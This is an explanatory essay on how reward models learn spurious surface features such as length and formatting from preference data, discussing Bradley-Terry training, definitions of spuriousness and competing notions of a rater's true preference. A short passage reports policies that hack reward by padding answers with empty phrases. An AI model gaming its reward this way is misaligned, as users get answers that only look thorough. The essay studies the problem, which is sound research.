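# Telling spurious surface features from genuinely predictive ones in preference data

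## How a reward model learns from choices between answers

Preference data record which of two answers someone chose. Developers of AI assistants collect many of these records because it is very hard to write down a rule for what makes an answer good, but most people can choose between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train one model to predict these choices and a second model, the assistant, to produce answers that the first model scores highly.

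Choices between answers depend on surface features as well as content, and raters more often choose answers that are longer, more heavily formatted or more confident in tone. A surface feature is a property that a program can measure without judging what the answer says. Sometimes the longer answer wins because it contains something the shorter one lacks, and sometimes it only looks more thorough. The recorded choice is the same in both cases, so a model that learns only from these records has no direct way to tell them apart.

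### From a choice to a score

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt (the user's request) and a label recording which one a rater chose. The rater is usually a person, though developers also use AI models. The label may not mark the better answer, since a rater can be in a hurry or know little about the subject.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on labels so that it scores chosen answers higher than rejected ones. They then use it to train the policy, the language model that writes the answers. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Users interact only with the policy, but its training uses the reward model's scores in place of raters' judgments, so the reward model's mistakes carry over to it.

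The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. In the form that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give for reward models, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

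Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%.

Training fits the model's scores to the raters' choices. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss does not depend on why the rater chose an answer, so the model can reduce it by using any property of the answers that helps predict which one was chosen.

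The formula uses only the differences between scores. If a reward model added 5 points to every answer to one prompt, its predictions would not change. Comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one reason why many different reward functions can explain the same preference data. An answer about bicycles that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 2, because they respond to different prompts.

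The standard objective for training the policy is to maximize its average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the best policy produces each answer with a probability proportional to (its probability under the starting model) × e^(score/β). A constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore cancels out, but differences between scores have a large effect. A lead of 1 point multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer against the other by e², or about 7, when β = 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A modest error in the scores can thus produce a strong tendency in the policy.

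Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss has the same logistic form. As Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning*, DPO replaces the score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current policy and its probability when training began. Surface features pose the same difficulty under both methods.

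### Four answers about a squealing brake

Suppose a user writes, "My bicycle's disc brakes squeal. How do I stop it?" The rotor is the metal disc on the wheel, the pads are the blocks that grip it, and the caliper is the clamp that holds the pads. Here are four possible answers.

| Answer | Text | Words | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Squealing usually means there is dirt or oil on the rotor. Clean it with isopropyl alcohol and a fresh cloth. | 20 | Short and right |
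| B | The text of A, then: Squealing brakes are a common problem that many cyclists run into, and the noise can be very annoying. Luckily the fix above is simple, and following it carefully should help. | 50 | A plus padding (words that add no useful content) |
| C | The text of A, then: If the noise persists, check the pads: sand them lightly if they are shiny, and replace them if oil has soaked in. Also make sure that the caliper is centred. | 50 | A plus useful checks |
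| D | The text of A, then: If the noise persists, check the pads: put a few drops of light oil on each one, and spin the wheel once. Also make sure that the caliper is centred. | 50 | Dangerous: oily pads lose their grip, and the bicycle may not stop |

Suppose a reward model only counts the words in an answer and divides by 30. Answer A scores 0.67 and the other three score 1.67. The model predicts the label correctly whenever the rater chose the longer answer. If that happens in 60 pairs out of 100, the model is right 60 times out of 100 without using the answers' content. That rate is in line with the 56–63% that Wang and colleagues quote for open preference datasets.

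Training would also set the size of the bonus. Suppose every pair had the same difference in length and the longer answer won 60% of the time. The loss would then be lowest when the longer answer scored log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the shorter one. The average loss would fall from 0.693, the value for a model that gives every answer the same score, to 0.673. This gain is small but very easy to obtain.

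For the brake answers, the word-counting model gives B a 73% chance of winning against A, although B contains no advice that is missing from A. If the rater did choose B, the prediction counts as a success. The model also gives C a 73% chance against A because C is longer. C is in fact more useful, so the model is right by luck. C and D have the same length, so the model gives each a 50% chance, treating sanding a shiny pad and oiling it as equally good advice. It also ranks D, the dangerous answer, above A.

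A milder version of this error is easy to find in real reward models. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used an existing reward model to score three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing one word so that it wrongly named entanglement lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the shorter wrong version has about a 50% chance of being preferred to the correct one, and the longer wrong version has about a 54% chance.

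To measure the effect beyond one example, the same researchers built a benchmark with more than a thousand prompts. They took pairs of correct and incorrect answers and had a language model rewrite each answer in plainer styles, so that each had a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type). In open-ended chat, the concise version of a correct answer averages 40 tokens, or word pieces, and the formatted version averages 423. The benchmark has three parts: the correct answer has the richer style in the Easy part, both answers have the same style in the Normal part, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in the Hard part.

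With ordinary Bradley-Terry training, accuracy still falls steeply from Easy to Hard. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model this way and measured 87.6% accuracy on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.3%, 74.4% and 41.3% for a smaller model trained on different data. The Normal figures are well above 50%, so these models do pick up content. The Hard figures are below 50%, which means that when style and correctness conflict, the models choose the answer with the favored style more often than the correct one. Other reward models do better on Hard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports Hard scores that rise from 54.8% to 70.1% as its models, all trained on the same carefully selected pairs, grow from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The selection took a lot of work, though. According to Wang and colleagues, it kept 26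 million of 40 million pairs.

### Why training favours features that are easy to compute

Researchers had earlier found the same pattern in image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. In the paper's simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved. A person would have used shape, but position fit the training pictures equally well. The paper attributes the network's preference partly to the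 usual classification loss, which puts little pressure on a network to learn other features once a simple predictor works, and partly to stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training procedure, which favours simple functions. Word count plays the same role in preference data as position does in this example, because a model can read it off every answer but can detect the fault in D only if it has learned something about brakes.

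The lean towards simple functions is known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues joined pairs of pictures, either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, and trained several large networks to tell the two classes apart. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, yet the networks trained on both halves used only the digit, and swapping the vehicles at random made no difference to their output. In a second experiment, on artificial data, a simple feature predicted the class with 95% accuracy, while each of several complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature, despite the 5% error. This result is stronger than the first because it shows that training can miss a better predictor that is present in the data. However, both datasets were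 built to bring out the effect, and the researchers only conjecture that it holds more widely.

More recent work examines when a network stops relying on a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. Describing a rule takes L bits, and correcting its imperfect predictions takes D extra bits per example, so the total over N examples is L + N·D. A shortcut has a small L and a large D. A complex but more accurate rule replaces it only once N exceeds (L of the complex rule − L of the shortcut) / (D of the shortcut − D of the complex rule), so more data can remove a network's reliance on a shortcut. In tests on handwritten digits with misleading colours, the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. However, more data also led the network away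 from the digit and towards a complicated watermark when the watermark predicted the training labels even better. It is less certain whether all this carries over to reward models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that language models learn to rely on the easiest of several usable features, including stylistic cues. But *Position* (2026) cautions that the real bias may be towards patterns that are frequent in the data, which are often simple as well. The theory of Marty and colleagues also deals with features that do not overlap, while length overlaps with content all the time.

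### Which part of the prediction to keep

Simplicity bias cannot be the whole explanation. If raters tend to prefer long answers, length predicts the label, and a learner without that bias would use it too. Moya and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Differences in a surface feature may predict the winner directly, or they may predict it because they correlate with differences in substance. Both depend only on the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source removes neither. In the experiment with coloured digits, extra data helped because the digit's shape predicted the labels better than its colour did. When raters reward length for its own sake, the labels provide no such reason to ignore it.

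The policy then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes policies that raise their scores by padding their answers with repeated statements and empty phrases, whether or not the answers become more helpful or accurate. In the brake example, such a policy would write answers like B.

Deducting reward for every extra word would penalize C exactly as it penalizes B, even though the 30 words C adds to A are worth having. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model rewards wordiness in answers to mathematics questions, while some of the newest ones make the opposite mistake and penalize it. A reward model shouldn't ignore length altogether either, because features such as length are partly informative about quality, as Lamparth and colleagues note. They also note that preference data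 can leave a misleading feature indistinguishable from a relevant one. If raters choose B over A and C over A equally often, the labels and word counts are the same for both pairs. Length then predicts the label in each pair, but the data don't show which part of that predictive power the reward model should keep.

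## What it means for a feature to be spurious

Researchers use the word "spurious" in several ways. Statisticians have traditionally used it for a correlation without a direct causal explanation, while machine-learning researchers use it more loosely. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something in the input that an analyst thinks should not matter.

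Four meanings of "spurious" are useful for preference data, and the same extra words can be spurious under one meaning but not another. In the brake example, A is a short, correct answer, and B, C and D each add 30 words to it. B adds padding, C adds useful checks, and D adds advice that includes a dangerous instruction.

| Meaning | A feature is spurious if | The 30 extra words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstable | it predicts the label in one dataset but not in another | Spurious if raters elsewhere do not favour longer answers |
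| 2. Non-causal | it predicts the label but has no effect on the rater's choice | Not spurious if the padding itself leads raters to choose B over A |
| 3. Quality-neutral | it affects the choice but makes no difference to quality once the rest of the answer is fixed | Spurious in B, where the words add no advice |
| 4. Disowned | it affects the choice in a way that the rater would reject on reflection | Spurious if a rater who chose B takes the choice back after a careful second reading |

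The quality-neutral meaning matters most for training a reward model, because a policy should not learn to write words that don't help the user. From here on, an unqualified "spurious" has this meaning.

### Patterns that change between datasets

People who call unstable features spurious assume that a dependable relationship should hold wherever the data come from. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) describes the principle that a model should learn only relationships that stay the same across its training environments, such as encyclopaedias, news and social media. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a well-known example of an unstable relationship from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "not" predict contradiction in examples that crowd workers wrote for the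 task, but not in text from more natural conditions.

Raters also reward different things in different preference datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a dataset as a short list of principles in plain English. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices in individual preference pairs, for example that the more polite answer should win. The method merges near-duplicates and then tests each remaining principle on every pair. In each test, a language model identifies which answer the principle favours or marks the principle as not relevant. A principle reconstructs a label if it favours the answer the rater chose.

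Lamparth and colleagues report a comparison from this work in which the principle of preferring neutrality over information reconstructs 58.0% of the relevant labels in PRISM, a dataset with raters from diverse demographic groups, but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena, which crowdsources its comparisons. Chatbot Arena raters therefore chose against the principle more often than with it, and a reward model that had learned only this principle from PRISM would get most of those pairs wrong. Raters may not have had neutrality in mind, since a neutral answer may also differ from its rival in other ways. The two datasets also contain different prompts and answers. Findeis and colleagues call their summaries lossy and say that other summaries could fit the same data.

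The choice of raters also matters. Lamparth and colleagues cite *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2026) for the point that the same reward model can seem to rely on different features depending on which group of raters labelled the data used to check it. They also describe a study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026) in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate the same answers about mental health. Agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, not just noise.

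Raters' instructions are another likely source of differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose 3,603 raters, in five countries, were told to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. Raters for other datasets often work from an external rubric. Even with a shared rubric, raters can disagree, because those who hold the same values may understand a word like "helpful" differently, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out.

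Instability is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify the features that a reward model should ignore. If cyclists at home choose C over A in 70% of pairs, but cyclists reading on a phone at the roadside do so in only 45%, then length and the presence of the pad checks are both unstable predictors, even though the checks are good advice in both places. Padding could be a stable predictor if raters everywhere are in a hurry and mistake a long answer for a thorough one.

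### Length can cause the choice without improving the answer

A non-causal feature predicts the label only because of something else the two have in common. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with restaurant reviews that tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi. Suppose 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticize sushi, 10% criticize pizza and 10% praise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is then positive 80% of the time. Yet changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentence positive.

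Length could be a spurious feature in preference data if stronger language models write answers that are both longer and more often correct, and raters look only at correctness. Model strength would then be a confounder, a common cause of the length and the label. Length would predict the label, but padding an answer would not change which answer raters choose.

Comparing A with B tests whether length itself affects the label. B is A plus padding, so if raters choose B 60% of the time when the two answers appear in random order, the padding must be the reason. Length then has a causal effect on the label, so it is not spurious in the non-causal sense. It is still spurious in the quality-neutral sense, because B gives the cyclist no advice that A lacks. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes this possibility in its causal diagram of reward modelling, where an arrow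 directly from the spurious factor, such as length, to the rater's label represents the bias in human labels.

Researchers in sentiment analysis rarely need to distinguish features that cause the label from features the model should use, because the label records the sentiment that the model should predict. In preference data, the label records the rater's choice, which may not match the quality of the answers. Padding, for example, affects the choice without affecting the quality.

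Eisenstein connects the unstable and non-causal meanings by arguing that non-causal features are unlikely to be reliable in new settings, because how often things occur together changes more easily than what words mean. This argument does not help with padding. If raters respond to length itself, the relationship is causal and may well hold from one dataset to the next.

A feature can also affect the label without correlating with it. In Eisenstein's example, a reviewer can express approval with "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing". If all reviewers negate half the time, whatever their opinion, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, but removing the negation from a sentence still reverses its meaning. Similarly, suppose that half the longer answers in a dataset are like B and half are like D, and that raters prefer B to A as often as they prefer A to D.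 Length will then not predict the label, even though raters still respond to padding. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of spuriousness is meaningful without knowledge of the task.

### Choices that raters would take back

A rater may choose the longer of two responses because it looks thorough, and notice only on a second reading that it says nothing new. The rater would then no longer accept length as a reason for the choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes conditions that make such choices more likely. Raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. When a response has both strengths and weaknesses, raters construct a judgment from whichever aspect stands out. If the rating form requires a choice and the rater is unsure, the recorded choice may not reflect a preference at all.

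A rater who knows little about brakes might choose D over A for its extra detail, then reverse the choice once a mechanic explains what oil does to brake pads. That mistake concerns the answer's content as well as its length. Another rater might choose C over A only because C is longer, without reading the checks. On reflection, this rater would stand by the choice but not the reason for it. Length is therefore spurious if the test is whether the rater endorses the reason, but not if the test is whether the rater would choose differently.

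Whether people would disown a feature on reflection doesn't determine whether it affects quality. For example, response B tells the reader that the fix is simple. This contains no useful advice, but a nervous beginner might still want the reassurance after thinking it over. Whether that preference should count towards quality depends on what the label is supposed to measure.

### Invariance when one feature changes

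Veitch and colleagues turn the idea of ignoring a feature into an exact condition, which they call counterfactual invariance. Let Z be something that should not influence a model's predictions, and let X be the text. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed fixed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

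Wang, Zhao and colleagues apply the same condition to reward models, replacing X with a prompt and its answer. The word-counting reward model from the brake example fails this condition because padding alone raises the score.

The same equation can express two of the four meanings. Invariance to length means that length is non-causal if f is the rater's choice, and that length makes no difference to quality if f is the quality of the answer. A developer has good reason to demand invariance from the reward model only if length makes no difference to quality, and the developer cannot determine that from the equation. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for a given use.

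The effect of length also depends on what "all else" includes. Keeping A's advice and adding words until it reaches 50 gives B. If the writer is instead asked to aim for 50 words from the start, they may use the extra space for the pad checks, which gives C. Veitch and colleagues describe a similar case, in which enthusiasm leads a reviewer to write a longer and more detailed review, and readers find the review more helpful because of that content.

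Veitch and colleagues reserve the term "purely spurious" for the narrower case where, setting aside any non-causal link between Z and the label, the parts of the text that Z does not influence contain everything useful for predicting the label. The writer's target length fails this test because it influences whether the checks appear, and the checks help predict the label. A reward model invariant to the target length would have to ignore the checks and give A and C the same score. They point out that an invariant model excludes such information even when it would be useful in every setting. Anyone using a training method built on invariance therefore needs to choose Z carefully.

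### Expected quality, given the other features

Lamparth and colleagues define spuriousness in terms of quality from the start. They assume a true reward R, a number that expresses how good an answer really is, and a list of features that someone can measure. By their Definition 3.3, length is spurious if learning an answer's length does not change its expected true reward for anyone who already knows the prompt and the answer's other features:

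E[R | prompt, other features, length] = E[R | prompt, other features].

E is the average over the answers that match the description after the vertical bar. Features that fail the condition are called "structurally relevant". Another way to picture the condition is that, if length is spurious, replacing a small share of the answers with versions that differ only in length does not change the average true reward.

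The averages come from a chosen collection of prompts and answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. Both this collection and the list of features affect whether a feature counts as spurious. Suppose an answer about the brake earns 2 points for the correct fix and 1 for each useful check, and loses 5 for a dangerous instruction. A and B have a true reward of 2. C has the correct fix and two useful checks, so it gets 4. D has the correct fix, one useful check and one dangerous instruction, so it gets −2.

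If the list contains word count, useful checks and dangerous instructions, word count is spurious, because answers that match on the other two features have the same reward at any length. If word count is the only feature on the list, whether it is spurious depends on which answers are in the collection. With equal numbers of B and C, the 50-word answers average 3 points, compared with 2 for A, so word count is structurally relevant. With two answers like C for every one like D, the 50-word answers average (4 + 4 − 2) / 3 = 2 points, so word count is spurious by the definition, even though every 50-word answer in the collection is either better or worse than A.

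Lamparth and colleagues also give a causal version. A feature is causally spurious if it has no direct effect on true reward, and any effect it has passes through other features on the list. The two versions agree only under strong assumptions: the features must be able to vary separately in the data, no hidden factor may influence both the features and the reward, and different influences must not cancel out exactly, as they do in the mixture of C and D. Preference data cannot fully reveal the causal structure. Lamparth and colleagues treat the causal version as the basic idea and the version with averages as a cautious approximation to it.

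Lamparth and colleagues use length as their main example of a partially informative feature, one that reflects partly quality and partly appearance. They suggest that length contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness, and it is also connected with hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Definition 3.3 will usually class such a feature as structurally relevant. However, whether an effect counts as direct depends on which features are on the list. If someone could measure comprehensiveness and add it as a feature, the effect of length would pass through it, and length might become spurious. The features they have in mind are surface features, so length stands in for unmeasured content. They accept that two classes cannot separate the useful part of a feature from the useless part, and that informativeness is a matter of degree.

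### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a related distinction between features that have nothing to do with a label and features that a correct prediction needs but cannot rely on alone. A director's name in a film review is the first kind, because replacing Spielberg's name with another director's does not change whether the review is positive. The word "not" can be the second kind. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence about the differential compounding to a hefty sum, and removing "not" removes the contradiction, but many sentences that contain "not" contradict nothing.

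Two probabilities express the difference:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone removed or replaced the feature, in an example that has both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither.

The director's name has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition may be too strict, because context can alter the effect of almost any feature, so nearly every feature would count as spurious.

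The distinction applies well to length if "thorough" replaces the label. Cutting C to 20 words would almost certainly remove some of its checks, so its length is close to necessary for its thoroughness. Adding 30 words to A makes it thorough only if they are the right words, as they are in C but not in B, so length is far from sufficient. The padding in B is neither necessary nor sufficient for thoroughness.

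Joshi and colleagues also tried to erase each kind of feature from a language model they had trained on balanced natural language inference data. Step by step, they removed from the model's internal representations whatever a simple classifier could use to detect the feature. Removing information about "!!", which they had added to some of the sentences, had no significant effect on accuracy. Removing information about the word overlap between the two sentences sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group of examples, including pairs with high overlap in which neither sentence followed from the other. Chatbot answers are much more complicated than sentence pairs, but length resembles word overlap more than it resembles "!!".

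### Hard cases

Length can affect quality even when the content is fixed, because some users ask for a particular length. Suppose someone asks for a 500-word essay on disc brakes and receives two drafts that make the same points, one in 500 words and one in 300. Only the longer draft follows the instruction, but a reward model that was invariant to length would wrongly score both equally. Definition 3.3 solves part of this problem because it compares answers to the same prompt. However, it classifies each feature once for the whole collection, and the condition must hold for almost all the prompts and answers. A small share of prompts that request a length is therefore enough to make length structurally relevant everywhere, including for the brake question.

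Separate verdicts for different kinds of request would avoid this. Another remedy is to measure how far an answer's length is from the requested length, which also distinguishes a 500-word essay from a 900-word one. But a writer can reach 500 words by padding, so a draft that meets the request may still contain words that serve no other purpose.

Partially informative features create a different difficulty. Suppose that raters choose B over A 60% of the time and C over A 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B leads A by 0.41 points and C leads A by 1.10. If 30 extra words look equally impressive whatever their content, appearance accounts for 0.41 points of C's lead and the checks for the other 0.69. A reward model given only word counts cannot learn this division. If its training data had equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, the longer answer would win 67.5% of the time,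 and the model would give both B and C a lead of 0.73. That is close to the 0.69 that C's checks contribute, but far too much for B. The assumption that extra words look equally impressive may be wrong, since padding could look less impressive next to real advice.

Padding can also make an answer worse. B has two and a half times as many words as A, so it takes longer to read. If quality includes the user's time, the extra length makes B worse than A, and Definition 3.3 would class length as structurally relevant, just as it would if the extra words helped. Testing only whether a feature affects quality will therefore miss features that raters reward even though they make answers worse. For those cases it is better to compare how much raters reward the feature with how much it improves the answer.

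A last problem arises when a feature cannot change while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of length and the number of exclamation marks. A long answer and a short one can have the same number of exclamation marks, but a very short answer has no room for twenty. The same limit applies to bullet points and headings. In the extreme case, the other features completely determine the one in question. Its value then adds no information, so it is spurious under Definition 3.3 whether or not it matters. This would happen with a list containing the number of words, the number of sentences and the average sentence length, because any two of these determine the third.

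To rule out such cases, Lamparth and colleagues assume that for almost every answer there is another possible answer that differs in one chosen feature and matches on all the others. They call this assumption fragile for natural language and treat their definition as an approximation where it fails. The assumption fails for length if the content has to stay the same. A writer can always pad an answer without changing its advice, but can shorten it only until the advice no longer fits. Wang, Zhao and colleagues note how hard it is to make a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer. Answer A has only 20 words, and no five-word version could contain the same instructions. The separate effect of length can therefore be measured only by adding words to the shortest version that contains all the advice, since any further cut would also remove content.

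## What the "true preference" behind a label could be

Padding is a spurious feature only if the longer answer, B, is no better than A, and the label alone cannot establish that. If a developer defines the better answer as the one the rater chose, then a rater who picks B because it is longer has made no mistake, and a reward model that scores B higher for the extra words has learned the right thing. To call the extra words a shortcut, the developer needs a standard by which the label can be wrong. Researchers often call this standard the rater's true preference, but they disagree about what it is.

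### Five candidates

At least five things could serve as the standard:

- the choice as made, which is whatever the rater recorded
- the stable choice, which the rater makes again when the same comparison comes back later, in another order or in other words
- the informed choice, which the rater would make with more time, more knowledge or better tools
- the user's later judgment, after acting on the answer
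- an outside standard, such as correctness, which does not depend on anyone's approval

Suppose someone who cycles to work but has never repaired a brake compares the four brake answers in pairs. The rater first ranks them D, C, B, A, because long answers look thorough and oil sounds like a good cure for a squeal. A week later, the rater sees the same pairs with the order of the answers in each pair reversed. The rater still prefers C and D to A and B, but now picks C over D and A over B. Then a mechanic explains what oil does to brake pads, and the rater reads every answer to the end. The ranking is now C, A, B, D, with B below A because it takes longer to read and gives no more advice.

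The user's later judgment depends on what was wrong with the bicycle. All four answers start with the same fix. If a dirty rotor caused the noise, that fix works and the user never needs the later steps, so the four answers are about equally good. If the pads were shiny, C solves the problem, A and B leave the noise unchanged, and D leaves the user with a bicycle that may not stop.

| Standard | Ranking of the four answers | What counts as an error in a label |
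|---|---|---|
| Choice as made | D, C, B, A | Nothing, except a slip such as clicking on the wrong answer |
| Stable choice | C and D above A and B, with no order inside either group | A choice that the rater does not repeat |
| Informed choice | C, A, B, D | A choice that the rater would reverse with more time or knowledge |
| User's later judgment | All level if the rotor was dirty; C, then A and B, then D if the pads were shiny | A choice of the answer that served the user worse |
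| Correctness | A, B and C level, then D | A choice of the less correct answer |

The standards disagree most on B versus A, the comparison that isolates padding. A reward model should score B higher if the standard is the choice as made, and A higher if it is the informed choice. The stable choice doesn't settle which should score higher. The two differ only in reading time when judged by correctness or by a user who has acted on the advice.

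Each candidate for the true preference has a weakness. The stable choice includes any mistake the rater makes consistently, and this rater preferred D to A both times. The informed choice depends on which information someone chooses to give the rater. A user's later judgment reflects luck as well as the quality of the advice, and it can come too early, since someone who followed D might be satisfied until the first steep hill. Correctness doesn't distinguish C from A, although most people would want the extra checks. A points system like the earlier one does distinguish them, but someone has to choose the points.

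Ordinary preference data rarely show even whether a rater would make the same choice again. If B wins 60% of its comparisons with A, it could be that 60% of raters always choose B, or that every rater chooses B 60% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice.

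### Keeping only the choices that never conflict

Economists have a similar problem. They traditionally use people's choices to infer what makes them better off, but people often choose inconsistently. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) keep the choices that never conflict and draw no conclusion from the rest.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach on the grounds that analysts can observe choices but may be unable to verify claims about the objectives behind them. People's choices are also partly coherent, even when they break the usual rules of consistency, so an analyst can build on the coherent part without guessing at hidden objectives. In Bernheim and Rangel's notation, x P* y means, roughly, that the person never chooses y when x is available.

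For the cycling rater, P* ranks both C and D above A and B. It does not rank A against B, because each answer won once. P* is an exact version of the stable choice. Under weak assumptions it contains no cycles, such as x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any criterion that makes more distinctions must at some point overrule a choice.

Because P* ranks C above A only if A is never chosen over C, a single lapse can leave the pair unranked. Suppose a rater picks C over A 95% of the time. After 20 repetitions, the chance that A has never won is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so P* ranks fewer pairs as comparisons are repeated. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion cannot rank everything, and they allow principled refinements.

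Consistent mistakes are a more serious difficulty. The cycling rater chose D over A both times, so D P* A holds, and a criterion that never overrules choice must rank the dangerous answer, D, above A. An analyst could refine the criterion by discarding choices from raters who don't know what oil does to a brake pad. That would give a sensible ranking, but it would rely on the analyst's judgment about what raters ought to know, which can't be derived from the choices.

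### Whether a consistent preference lies underneath

Other economists are willing to overrule people's choices. When a person's decisions conflict, these economists treat some as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, and use that as the standard. This approach is called preference purification, and it corresponds to the informed choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

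Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject this approach. Their argument has four steps:

1. Purification requires a consistent preference that exists beneath a person's inconsistent choices and that correct reasoning would bring out.
2. When choices change with the context, psychology can explain the change, but the explanation does not identify one of the choices as correct.
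3. Advocates of purification give no account of the psychology of the person who reasons correctly. They take that person's rationality for granted.
4. Purification therefore pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and there is little reason to believe in such an agent.

The second step rests on experiments. In one, researchers gave some students a mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Losing a mug attracts more attention than gaining one, which explains the difference but doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they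 chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Their hunger at that moment was a poor reason for a choice about the following week, but this doesn't show that a healthy snack was the right choice.

Requiring consistency does not settle such cases either. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Write u for how much someone values a sum, and set u(0) = 0. The first preference means that

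u(500,000) > 0.1 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000).

Subtracting 0.89 × u(500,000) from both sides gives 0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.1 × u(2,500,000), which contradicts the second preference. Under standard decision theory, people must therefore change one of the two preferences, but as Infante and colleagues note, the theory doesn't determine which one.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is usually understood as coherence among a person's attitudes. Beck argues that purification needs no inner rational agent if it is understood in terms of structural rationality. This weakens the charge that purification depends on implausible psychology. It may not answer the objection about the mug, however, because someone could hold either valuation coherently.

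Infante and colleagues accept that some true preferences are uncontroversial. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. We can reasonably call that a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever the customer thinks. Choosing D over C is the same kind of mistake, given that cyclists want to be able to stop. Choosing between A and B is more like valuing the mug. One rater may like the reassurance in B while another finds it tiresome, and the same rater may feel differently on different days. Purification is therefore easier to defend for factual errors than for length and tone, where a developer would most like to use it.

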